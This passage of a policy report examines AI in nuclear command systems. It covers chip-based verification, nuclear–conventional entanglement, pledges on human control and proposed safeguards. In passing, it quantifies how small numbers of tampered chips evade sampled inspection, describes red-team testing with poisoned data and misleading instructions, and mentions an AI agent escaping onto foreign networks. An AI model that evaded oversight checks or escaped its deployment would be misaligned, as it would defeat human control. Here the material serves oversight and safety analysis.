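A sampling calculation shows why small violations are harder to catch. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with tamper-resistant processors that can prove how the chips have behaved. To catch sabotage at the factory, inspectors might test one finished device in every 1,000. If someone has tampered with *n* devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

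P(caught) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance of detection is about 63% with 1,000 tampered devices and about 1% with ten. Aarne and Petrie would add other checks, so these are not the odds for their whole system. But a project that needs only a few chips is much more likely to escape notice than one that needs thousands.

Even a perfect record of a chip's activity would not show what the chip was being used for. Aarne and Petrie concede that a chip could hardly detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Similarly, software that counts a rival's launchers in satellite images to verify a treaty may do exactly the same calculations as software that helps a planner target them. The important difference is who receives the result, which chips do not record.

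*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty aimed mainly at very large training projects, would require owners to switch off AI hardware if inspectors could not establish that it was free of prohibited activity. The owner of a commercial data centre could tolerate a shutdown, but no nuclear-armed state would switch off its missile-warning computers to satisfy inspectors.

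Aarne and Petrie also consider putting their processors into weapons to prove that a drone needs human approval before firing. They call the idea speculative. A state could stop the checks at any time, and in a war it might replace the restricted chip with an ordinary one.

Verification looks most promising for the largest general-purpose models. Baker and colleagues suggest that two of their methods might track even small uses of such a model if its parameters stayed encrypted and it ran only on monitored chips. Whistleblowers could also reveal a program's purpose, which inspectors cannot learn from chips, but a small secret project has few potential whistleblowers because it needs few people.

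*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* hypothesizes that computing power is a better guide to risk in military AI than in AI generally. If so, limits on computing power could work. The small detectors used to find missile sites are evidence against this for surveillance, but the hypothesis could still hold for models that plan operations.

### When nuclear and conventional forces share equipment

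Equipment shared by conventional and nuclear forces would complicate even a well-designed agreement. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argues that conventional weapons increasingly threaten the satellites, radars and communications on which nuclear command also depends. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls the danger an "incidental attack", in which one state strikes a shared system to gain an advantage in a conventional war and damages its opponent's nuclear command as a side effect.

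Acton's 2018 article describes three ways this could lead to nuclear war. The victim may fear that it is about to lose its nuclear forces and use them first, the familiar problem of crisis instability. It may mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or it may see itself losing the systems it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and feel pressure to act while it still can. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window".

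US radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska illustrate the risk. According to a report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they both warn of missile attacks and support missile defence, and Russia could feasibly attack them with conventional weapons. Russian commanders might want only to weaken the missile defences, but officials in Washington would see damage to the system that warns of a nuclear attack.

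AI could increase the incentive to attack the radars and satellites used for nuclear early warning. Acton warned that better early-warning technology would worsen the risk if it made those sensors more useful in conventional war. He was writing about sensors in general, but AI could have this effect by extracting tracks of aircraft and short-range missiles from data a military collected for nuclear warning. Each new conventional user would give an enemy another reason to attack the sensor.

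A ban on attacking nuclear command systems is hard to negotiate because it would also protect the conventional forces that share those systems. A state that expected to need to attack those systems in a conventional war would have a reason to refuse. Its opponent might even mix nuclear and conventional equipment deliberately to protect the conventional equipment from attack.

Historical evidence suggests that states have had more ordinary motives for entangling their nuclear and conventional forces. The Carnegie report attributes the Soviet and Russian habit of basing the two together to cost and administrative convenience rather than a plan to deter attack. Acton says that efforts to save money after the Cold War left the US nuclear command system with fewer back-ups. If tight budgets caused much of the entanglement, more money could reduce it, for example by paying for separate satellites.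 But the Pentagon's plan to connect NC3 to its wider command network would entangle nuclear and conventional forces further.

Acton bases his argument on military plans and on reasoning about how leaders would react, because no war between the United States and China or Russia has tested it. He thinks the same risks are likely between other nuclear-armed states but has not studied them in detail. Ambassador Zamir Akram of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, has made a similar point about South Asia. According to Nazir and Imtiaz, he thinks new technologies have made entanglement more complicated, making escalation quicker and de-escalation harder.

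A rule about AI could address only part of this danger. Acton points out that NATO has few forces near the Baltic states and would have to send reinforcements in a war with Russia. To give them time to arrive, the United States would probably strike targets deep inside Russia, including command systems. Stationing more troops in the region would reduce the need for those strikes, but Russia would see it as a provocation. The pressure to attack shared systems comes from geography and war plans, and would exist even if neither side used AI.

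### Many offices and private suppliers

Responsibility for the Minab strike was hard to assign. The Defense Intelligence Agency, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir each controlled one part of the process, and none was accountable for how the parts worked together.

The use of AI that affects nuclear decisions could involve several offices. Intelligence agencies buy AI to analyse reports, cyber commands use it to protect networks, and procurement officials write the contracts. An agency buying a language model has little reason to ask how its summaries might affect a nuclear alert, and the officers in charge of nuclear command may not know about the purchase. Acton has proposed making one senior official responsible for the risk of entanglement across all military activities.

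Diplomacy is similarly divided. SIPRI found that states had discussed AI in nuclear forces only as a small part of wider talks on either AI or nuclear weapons. Expertise is also unevenly spread. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, defence officials led the early efforts to regulate autonomous weapons with little advice from AI researchers, and armed forces around the world have said they lack the expertise to keep their rules up to date.

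AI is also hard to govern because private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. These companies may give national interests less weight than commercial ones. SIPRI expects some contractors and subcontractors in the nuclear supply chain to adopt AI, which could bring it into nuclear work without any official deciding to use it. Governments can also come to depend on a supplier, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic.

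These problems are serious, but governments have dealt with versions of them before. Private companies own most of the chemical industry and lobbied to protect their trade secrets during negotiations on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe note that the treaty still established intrusive inspections. A military customer also has considerable influence over its suppliers, as the changes to Maven after Minab showed.

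Divided responsibility also has advantages, since separate offices can catch one another's mistakes, as happened when officials questioned the ship report. Putting one office in charge of every system would remove some of those checks. It would be more useful to keep the offices independent and make someone responsible for the risks that arise between them.

### Limits that would also block useful systems

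A broad restriction on AI would remove some safety benefits as well as military ones. Shanahan lists better early warning, safer warheads and more reliable monitoring of arms control among the ways AI could make nuclear war less likely. A ban on software that recognises missile launchers would hinder both a planner preparing a first strike and an analyst checking that a rival was keeping to a treaty. A state that gave up AI that finds software flaws could leave its warning network open to an attacker who had not. Acton adds that a shift in favour of defence in cyberspace would reduce the danger to shared command systems.

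This objection is weakest where AI comes closest to the launch decision. A government that wanted to avoid war would gain little from letting a machine authorise a nuclear strike, and Shanahan considers such authorisation relatively easy to prohibit. The objection is stronger for surveillance and cyber defence, where the same software can protect one state and threaten another.

The benefits are also less certain than supporters sometimes suggest. Shanahan judges that making nuclear decisions much faster, or with less human involvement, is probably more dangerous than beneficial. A government that wanted to track a rival's missiles could also call almost any surveillance system early warning, so a general exemption for "defensive" AI would cover nearly everything.

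Negotiators have sometimes permitted a useful system while restricting a similar but more dangerous one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences but let both superpowers build new early-warning radars, as long as they were at the edge of the country and faced outward. A radar there could give warning but was poorly placed to guide interceptors across the interior. Each side could use satellites to check a radar's position and direction. Software can't be checked this way, though a treaty could still limit the radars, interceptors and missiles that use it.

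Aarne and Petrie consider a more ambitious bargain, in which a state would keep developing AI but promise not to create technology that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. They think restrictions on known threats, such as highly advanced missile defences, could be relatively feasible. Unforeseen threats are much harder to restrict, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor a country's entire research effort to rule them out.

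States would also want different agreements. A country that led in AI would prefer a narrow promise about nuclear deterrents, because it could keep most of the technology's other benefits. A country that was behind would worry about being too weak to bargain by the time a new threat appeared, so it would have reason to demand limits on AI as a whole while it still had influence. To accept those limits, the leading country would have to give up a large advantage before anyone could show that the threat was real.

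## What do existing commitments cover, and what do they leave out?

Since 2022 governments have made several promises about military AI, the clearest of which concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. None is a treaty, and most are political statements that a government could abandon without breaking any law. Differences in wording determine whether each promise covers the warning systems, intelligence reports and planning software that inform a nuclear decision.

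### The 2022 pledges

In October 2022, the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire described how the sentence originated. In 2021 a national commission on AI had recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a public promise that year, and Pentagon staff thought the idea strange. He believes the sentence got into the review almost because its drafters had bigger problems to argue about. It appears in a paragraph on how nuclear weapons might be used by accident, so the drafters were thinking mainly about unintended escalation.

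France, Britain and the United States had made a similar promise that summer in a joint working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said their long-standing policy was to keep "human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action. The American phrase is stricter, because a human in the loop has to approve an action, while a person can be involved without having the power to stop it.

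### Declarations on military AI in general

According to SIPRI, governments discussed military AI mostly in terms of autonomous weapons until 2023. In February of that year, the United States proposed a broader set of rules, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The first version repeated the nuclear promise, but the final version of November 2023 left it out. More than 50 states, including Britain and France, have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

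Under the final declaration, endorsing states should test AI systems throughout their working lives, train staff to guard against automation bias, have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration applies to surveillance data and decision support as well as weapons, so it covers many of the functions that the nuclear pledges leave out. It has no rule specific to nuclear weapons.

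A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in the same month. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported a general call for responsible use. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, this time without China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that brought back the nuclear promise in almost the same words as the 2022 working paper.

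Spain hosted the postponed third summit in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its principles. The United States and China did not, although both had supported the series when it began three years earlier.

### The Biden–Xi statement and US law

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It is the only one of these nuclear pledges that China has made jointly with a rival. American officials had worked towards it for about two years. McGuire points out that Beijing rarely says anything about nuclear policy.

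Vaddi calls the statement much simpler and less expansive than the American sentence of 2022. It covers only the decision itself, while the American sentence also covered the actions that inform it. Vaddi also would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

A month later, in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress declared a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It gave three examples: the way weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. Other pledges do not single out the authenticity of orders, as the second example does.

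A policy in a statute is harder to reverse than one in a posture review, which the next president can replace. But this provision does not ban any particular system or set a penalty. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have denied funding for any system that could launch nuclear weapons autonomously, but it did not pass.

### The General Assembly resolution

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. A year later it passed one on AI in nuclear command. Mexico proposed the text, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records.

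In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This goes well beyond the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies explaining how they would put human control into practice, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

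The preamble names several of the risks that experiments and past incidents have illustrated, including hallucinations, automation bias, intrusion into the software and less time to respond. It also recognises that AI could help verify disarmament.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. Six of the nine have nuclear weapons. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which would put China, India and Pakistan among the abstentions.

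Even a "demand" by the General Assembly is not legally binding, so the resolution created no new duty for the states that opposed it. France and Britain voted against it although its preamble quoted their own 2022 promise without criticism, so they are unlikely to have objected to human control itself. They may have been unwilling to extend their promise to entire command systems, or to let other states set the terms.

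Some of the opposition was to UN action on military AI more generally. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. That resolution received about 50 more votes in favour than the nuclear text did at the same stage, so adding nuclear command to the subject greatly reduced support.

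RSIS sees resolution 80/23 as a platform for continuing talks, while ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* describes it as a cautious step held back by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The resolution placed the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, but it is unclear whether a successor resolution followed. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *我が国核兵器廃絶のための決議案の国連総会本会議での採択* (2026), the Assembly adopted Japan's resolution on nuclear disarmament by 148 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026, but the announcement does not deal with AI.

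### China's white paper and the meetings of 2026

China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, returned to an older formula under which "relevant weapon systems" should stay under human control. The formula does not specify which weapons are relevant. If they include nuclear missiles, it could cover more than the 2024 statement, such as how a missile behaves after launch. If they are only autonomous conventional weapons, it leaves out the decision to use nuclear weapons. The white paper neither withdrew the 2024 statement nor built on it.

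The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was an obvious place to develop these promises, since all five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises belong to it. But the conference decides by consensus, so any of the five could have blocked a text. An agreement there would also have left out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In November the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) still described turning "a broad political principle into operational safeguards" as something that future agreements must do.

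*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days in June to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices. The meeting was an "informal exchange", a format for sharing views rather than making commitments.

The United States and China returned to the subject that autumn. After a September summit, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

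US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. If Bessent's account is accurate, this is the broadest promise the two countries have made, because it covers conventional as well as nuclear decisions. It also requires less, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation without reading it has still been involved. Without an agreed text, neither government can cite specific wording that the other has violated.

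In the most recent call, on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, so the countries most willing to endorse a rule about nuclear command are those without nuclear weapons.

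### Which functions the commitments reach

The table shows whether the main texts cover the functions AI now serves. "Conditional" means a text covers a function only if that function is critical to informing a decision on nuclear use.

| Commitment | Surveillance and warning | Cyber defence | Decision support | Launch authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review and joint working paper, 2022 | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Yes |
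| Political Declaration, final version, 2023 | Good practice only | Good practice only | Good practice only | No specific rule |
| REAIM blueprint, 2024 | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| US defence act for 2025 | Only as part of general safeguards | Partly, through the validation of orders | Only as part of general safeguards | Yes |
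| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Within nuclear command systems | Within nuclear command systems | Within nuclear command systems | Yes |
| China's white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| US–China understanding described by Bessent, 2026 | No | No | Yes, but unwritten | Yes, but unwritten |

Existing commitments cover the moment of nuclear launch best, and are weaker on the functions where armed forces actually use AI. They cover cyber defence least. None of the nuclear pledges treats it as a separate subject, although AI work on it already seems to be under way.

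There is also a trade-off between how much a text covers and who accepts it. The Biden–Xi statement covers one decision, and two rivals support it. The three Western nuclear powers accepted the broader 2022 wording. Resolution 80/23 covers entire command systems, and no nuclear-armed state appears to have voted for it. This pattern is what one would expect if governments were protecting their freedom to use AI in warning and planning, but three texts are too few to prove a rule, and politics also affected each outcome.

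### What "human control" means

Even the one point on which most governments agree is not fully settled. Su and colleagues found that states use "human in the loop", "human on the loop", "human control" and "meaningful human control" without agreed definitions. A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval to act, whereas one with a human on the loop acts by itself unless the person supervising it steps in. If the officer in charge of a launch does nothing, only the second system fires.

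The United States has promised human control of nuclear use, but for conventional weapons, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can be made well before a weapon strikes. An officer who fires a homing missile, for example, has judged the target legitimate but does not control the missile as it picks out a ship or a radar. American officials have preferred the word "judgment" because such missiles might not meet a strict requirement for human control.

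McGuire gives a similar reason for US opposition to a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which he expects the country will probably need. UN talks on these weapons ended in November 2026 with a weak text because of opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the text left open whether any future rules would be binding. So the talks have not produced an agreed definition of human control that nuclear negotiators could use.

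The nuclear promise also has difficult cases. Vaddi imagines a future president who approves an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces by choosing "option 1A" from a list. Autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike individual missile launchers. The president decided to use force, but nobody approved each target. No American nuclear weapon can do this today, and Vaddi was thinking about 30 years from now. The president's single decision would probably satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. The 2022 wording seems to require more, because choosing which launcher to hit is surely critical to "executing" the decision.

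McGuire thinks a human must always decide on the first use of nuclear weapons. But once a nuclear war has begun, he expects commanders to delegate many decisions and AI to make some of them. That is realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2022 commitment, which also promised a human in the loop for decisions to end nuclear use. To end a war, someone would have to be able to stop weapons that were already acting without further orders.

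China and the United States define nuclear command differently, so a promise by both countries to keep "NC3" under human control could cover more equipment in one country than in the other.

### How much does "critical to informing" cover?

The 2022 phrase is the main exception to the pattern in the table. Read literally, it covers far more than the launch order, because every step of the warning chain, from the first satellite detection to the list of options, informs the president's decision, and it is hard to argue that these steps are not critical.

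Its drafters did not intend to keep AI out of those steps. McGuire says the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" and that AI has to be throughout the system. He expects it to greatly improve early warning and detection. On this reading, the sentence allows AI at every step as long as a person is also there. It doesn't specify what that person has to know or be able to do.

Suppose that AI software combines infrared and radar reports and shows a duty officer a 90% probability of attack. The officer has 30 seconds, cannot see the underlying data and passes the figure on. The president then decides to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This satisfies the Biden–Xi statement, because a human made the decision. It probably satisfies the 2022 sentence as well, since the officer had to approve the assessment before it went forward. A critic could reply that nobody controlled the assessment in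 any useful sense. The 2022 sentence does not resolve this disagreement, because it defines neither "in the loop" nor "critical".

Resolution 80/23 more plausibly covers this case because it requires human oversight of the system as well as the decision. But it doesn't define oversight either, and the United States voted against it.

The ambiguity matters more as AI spreads through the commands that prepare nuclear decisions. Daryl Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission, where they help analyse large streams of data. The statement shows how far a command can adopt AI while the government's promise of human control stays in place, though it does not show that AI handles missile warnings.

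Kimball also worries that faster software could weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. Staff write those plans long before a crisis, and the plans determine which options a president will see. An AI system that helped select targets a year earlier could therefore shape the president's decision without being visibly involved when it is made. The word "informing" could cover this influence, but an official who wanted to exclude it would only have to argue that no single plan was critical.

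The phrase has also appeared inconsistently since 2022. The first version of the Political Declaration included it, but the final version did not. The Seoul blueprint included it again, and the Biden–Xi statement left it out. The General Assembly recalled the phrase in 2025 but attributed it only to France and Britain. The United States did not publish a new posture review that year, so the broad version of its promise rests on a document from a previous administration.

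### Why a narrow pledge is still worth having

The Biden–Xi statement leaves out almost everything that could mislead a president, but a government can tell fairly easily whether an action would break it. An engineer told to let software launch a missile by itself would know that this broke the commitment. Under broader wording, two honest officials could argue for years over whether a database was "critical to informing" a decision.

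McGuire argues that fully autonomous nuclear weapons would add only marginally to what missiles and crewed systems already provide, so the value of a norm against them may exceed their military benefit. A ban on AI in early warning would require states to give up a larger military benefit.

A public pledge could be particularly useful against threats of automatic nuclear launch. Surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state could gain some leverage by claiming to have an automatic launch system, but the threat works only if the opponent knows about it. A state that had signed a pledge would therefore have to break it openly to gain that leverage, and other governments would notice without inspectors.

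The argument is weaker for a system built as insurance, like the Soviet Perimetr, because it can work even if it is kept secret. A state could secretly build a fully automatic version while still promising human control, and the Biden–Xi statement gives other governments no way to check whether that promise is being kept.

Critics can fairly object that the pledge mostly forbids something no government says it wants to do. A leader could also use it to deflect questions about AI in warning and planning, where the risks are more immediate. But the critics' objection applies to many rules that governments adopt before the forbidden thing becomes attractive. The promise is easy to keep today because few commanders would trust software with a launch decision. If AI one day judges missile warnings more accurately than officers do, some officers will argue that a human only adds delay and error.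 An existing promise would give a president grounds to refuse them, and those officers would have to argue for abandoning a public commitment instead of quietly changing a procedure.

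## Which safeguards could fit a technology that crosses these functions?

A promise that a human will decide on nuclear use does not govern the software that supplies the information for that decision. Research groups have proposed further safeguards, including limits on what the software may do, tests, independent reviews and hotlines. To be practical, each safeguard must cover the intelligence and cyber systems that feed into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), others must be able to check that it is working, and armed forces must be willing to adopt it.

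### Limits by function and consequence

Rules based on what software does, rather than on its technical features, can also reflect how much harm an error would cause. More than 60 officials, engineers and researchers discussed this idea in Washington in February 2026. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), recommends specifying the system, the nuclear function it affects and the human's role before judging the risk.

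In a paper for the meeting, Austin Long of MIT ranked the main uses by risk. Long rated maintenance and logistics as low risk, partly because they resemble civilian work, and letting software decide on a launch as the highest risk. The paper also shows how a low-risk tool can gradually become riskier. US presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. Putting the same pages on a tablet might change little. But the tablet could then link to databases, predict what the president wants to know and finally recommend a course of action. Each step may be reasonable but probably adds risk.

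To stop this drift, the report proposes "firebreaks", under which a tool approved for support work could not be used for more sensitive tasks without new review, testing and authorisation. This rule is especially important for language models, because users can easily switch them from one task to another.

A ranking by function can still mislead. Long ranked planning among the safer functions and wrote that machine learning in the image analysis behind US targeting had not produced risky results so far. Less than three weeks after the meeting, US missiles hit the school in Minab, which Maven had reportedly recommended as a target. Nobody has established a fault in the software, but the strike shows how much harm can follow from a routine function. Rules should therefore be as strict as the worst plausible use of a tool's output requires, so software that counts trucks needs stricter controls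 once its counts can influence a nuclear alert.

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposed firmer limits in July 2026. He would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans. An inspector inside the building could easily confirm the disconnection, although a false assessment could still reach a commander by telephone. The targeting ban is harder to apply because officials would have to distinguish selecting a target from finding a possible one, and machine learning already does much of the first sorting of US satellite images.

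Kimball's organisation is working on more detailed rules with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, a group of former and serving European leaders. According to the Network's *Firebreaks*, specialists will draw up policy options, test them in tabletop exercises for the US case, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. The exercises should show early on which rules officers find unworkable, but they cannot show whether officers would follow the rules in a real alert.

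### Testing the software and its users

A 2025 policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, proposes a standard assessment with three parts:

- measuring how often a model invents content, using data like those it would meet in service
- watching operators use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
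- attacking it with known methods, such as poisoned data and misleading instructions

Strategic Command, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the nuclear weapons agency and two policy offices would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the arsenal's modernisation.

Armed forces would probably accept this plan, since they already test equipment and it relies on existing offices. But it covers only NC3 and warhead maintenance, so it would not apply to an intelligence agency's chatbot. Strategic Command would also be assessing tools it wants to use. Su and colleagues suggest a wider approach, in which regulators set stricter standards for any AI that might enter nuclear-related systems, much as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk civilian uses.

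Language models are easier to test than missile-warning detectors because they produce far more output. To be 95% confident that a model leaves a crucial fact out of fewer than one summary in 1,000, a command post would need about 3,000 test summaries without such an error, which a team could check in a few months. However, most of the test reports would come from quiet periods, and the team would have to repeat the test after a major update to the model.

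Safeguards also need to cover the people who use AI. In another paper for the Washington meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the vetting programme for people who work with US nuclear weapons will have to expand as AI enters command systems. Panda cites reported cases in which people's behaviour changed after they interacted with AI.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of how a country's nuclear weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, has promoted such reviews since 2020. According to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*, the US defence act for 2022 required one, the first in more than 30 years, and the reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress.

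In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but Williams doubts that either assumption holds for AI. She also notes that AI already supports work upstream of nuclear command.

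According to NTI, the US review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. That scope includes earlier stages than a rule about launch decisions would, but probably not the analyst's chatbot in the Chinese ship case. Shanahan wants risk assessments to also include conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and information networks.

A government can review its own forces without negotiating with anyone, so this is one of the easiest proposals to adopt. NTI has also taken the idea to Beijing. The main weakness is that scheduled reviews would quickly go out of date. Engineers made dozens of changes to Maven within months of the Minab strike, and a review every few decades, or even every few years, would be too infrequent to keep up with such changes. A new model or a new use should trigger a smaller review.

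### Records of origin and separate warning channels

Shanahan's proposed disclosure rule would show only that generative AI had contributed to an assessment. A fuller record would list the original sources, the software that processed them, the instructions a user gave it and the people who checked the result. The Federation of American Scientists asks more generally for "auditable lines of accountability".

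Such a record would cover upstream systems too, because it would travel with the information. It could also show that two apparently separate reports came from the same satellite image. Agencies could protect secret sources by using code numbers, as long as the same source always had the same number. But the record would not show whether a conclusion was correct, and it would be lost when someone retyped a sentence into a briefing. Armed forces would be more likely to accept it if software filled it in automatically.

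The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that decision-makers should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources. For missile warning, this could mean processing infrared and radar reports with different models, trained on different data by different teams. One of the two channels might use no machine learning. The channels would also need separate suppliers and databases, because even a small shared component makes joint false alarms much more common.

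Separate channels cost more and need additional secure computers, which the Pentagon lacks. They also conflict with its move towards common platforms. Missile-warning officers might accept the cost, since they already require confirmation from two kinds of sensor. Intelligence agencies have no equivalent rule and produce far more reports, so it would make sense for them to separate only the reports that could change a nuclear alert.

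### Agreements between rivals

Su and colleagues consider broad bans on AI unlikely because states want any advantage it might bring. They suggest that nuclear-armed states first name the features of AI systems they find destabilising. The states could then agree on limits on behaviour, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 for encounters between their navies.

Even behaviour can be hard to check. A rule might require AI-guided underwater drones to stay a certain distance from missile submarines, but to complain of a violation, a navy would have to reveal where its submarine had been. A ban on nuclear-armed autonomous vehicles would be simpler. Su and colleagues would extend the ban to vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that a state could not evade it by relabelling its vehicles.

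They do not think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is realistic, and in October 2025 they recommended developing ideas at the REAIM summits and in an existing group on nuclear disarmament. REAIM looks less promising now that most governments at its February 2026 summit have declined to endorse the principles. Larger forums also bring in states with different priorities. The United States dropped the human-control promise from the 2023 Political Declaration because officials from some non-nuclear states objected that it might seem to legitimise a human decision to use nuclear weapons.

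Confidence-building measures, such as notifications or information exchanges, lower suspicion between states without limiting their forces. The main recent example is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

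Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The definition of an incident also matters, because a government might warn a rival about an AI agent that had escaped onto foreign networks but would be much more reluctant to admit that its own warning software had made a mistake.

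Hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, in the newsletter logogram, notes that US calls to Beijing went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and a 2001 aircraft collision. A separate telephone link between the US and Chinese defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, far longer than a missile's flight. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two countries' talks on safety at sea. Officials who already know each other may be more likely to answer a call.

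### How the proposals compare

| Safeguard | Does it reach upstream systems? | Who could check it? | Would armed forces accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits by function and consequence | Yes, if they apply wherever an error could affect an alert | Domestic overseers | Probably for launch decisions, less readily for targeting |
| Disconnecting warning AI from launch authority | No | Inspectors with access to the site | Probably |
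| Risk-assessment framework | Not as proposed | The Pentagon offices that run it | Probably |
| Fail-safe review with AI included | Partly | An independent committee and legislators | Yes in the United States, which has held a review; unclear elsewhere |
| Records of origin | Yes | Auditors with security clearance | Possibly, if the records are automatic |
| Separate models for warning channels | Mainly warning systems | Engineers and cleared reviewers | Possibly, despite the cost |
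| Limits on behaviour | They limit effects, whatever the software | Rivals, when they can observe the behaviour | Only if rivals do the same |
| US–China incident channel | Only after someone reports an incident | Each government sees whether the other responds | Both governments have agreed in principle |

Rivals could verify few of these safeguards, but this matters less than it would for a missile treaty because most of them protect a state from its own mistakes. For example, a government that runs its radar and infrared channels on separate software is safer even if rivals can't confirm that it does so.

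### A summarising model in a command post

Suppose a nuclear command post uses a language model to summarise satellite and cyber reports. During a tense week, a rival moves 12 missile launchers out of their base for an exercise. Image software finds them, and an analyst correctly reports that the launchers have moved and that this happens every year. On the same day, a cyber team finds the rival's spying software on the link to a radar station and reports that it has been there for two years.

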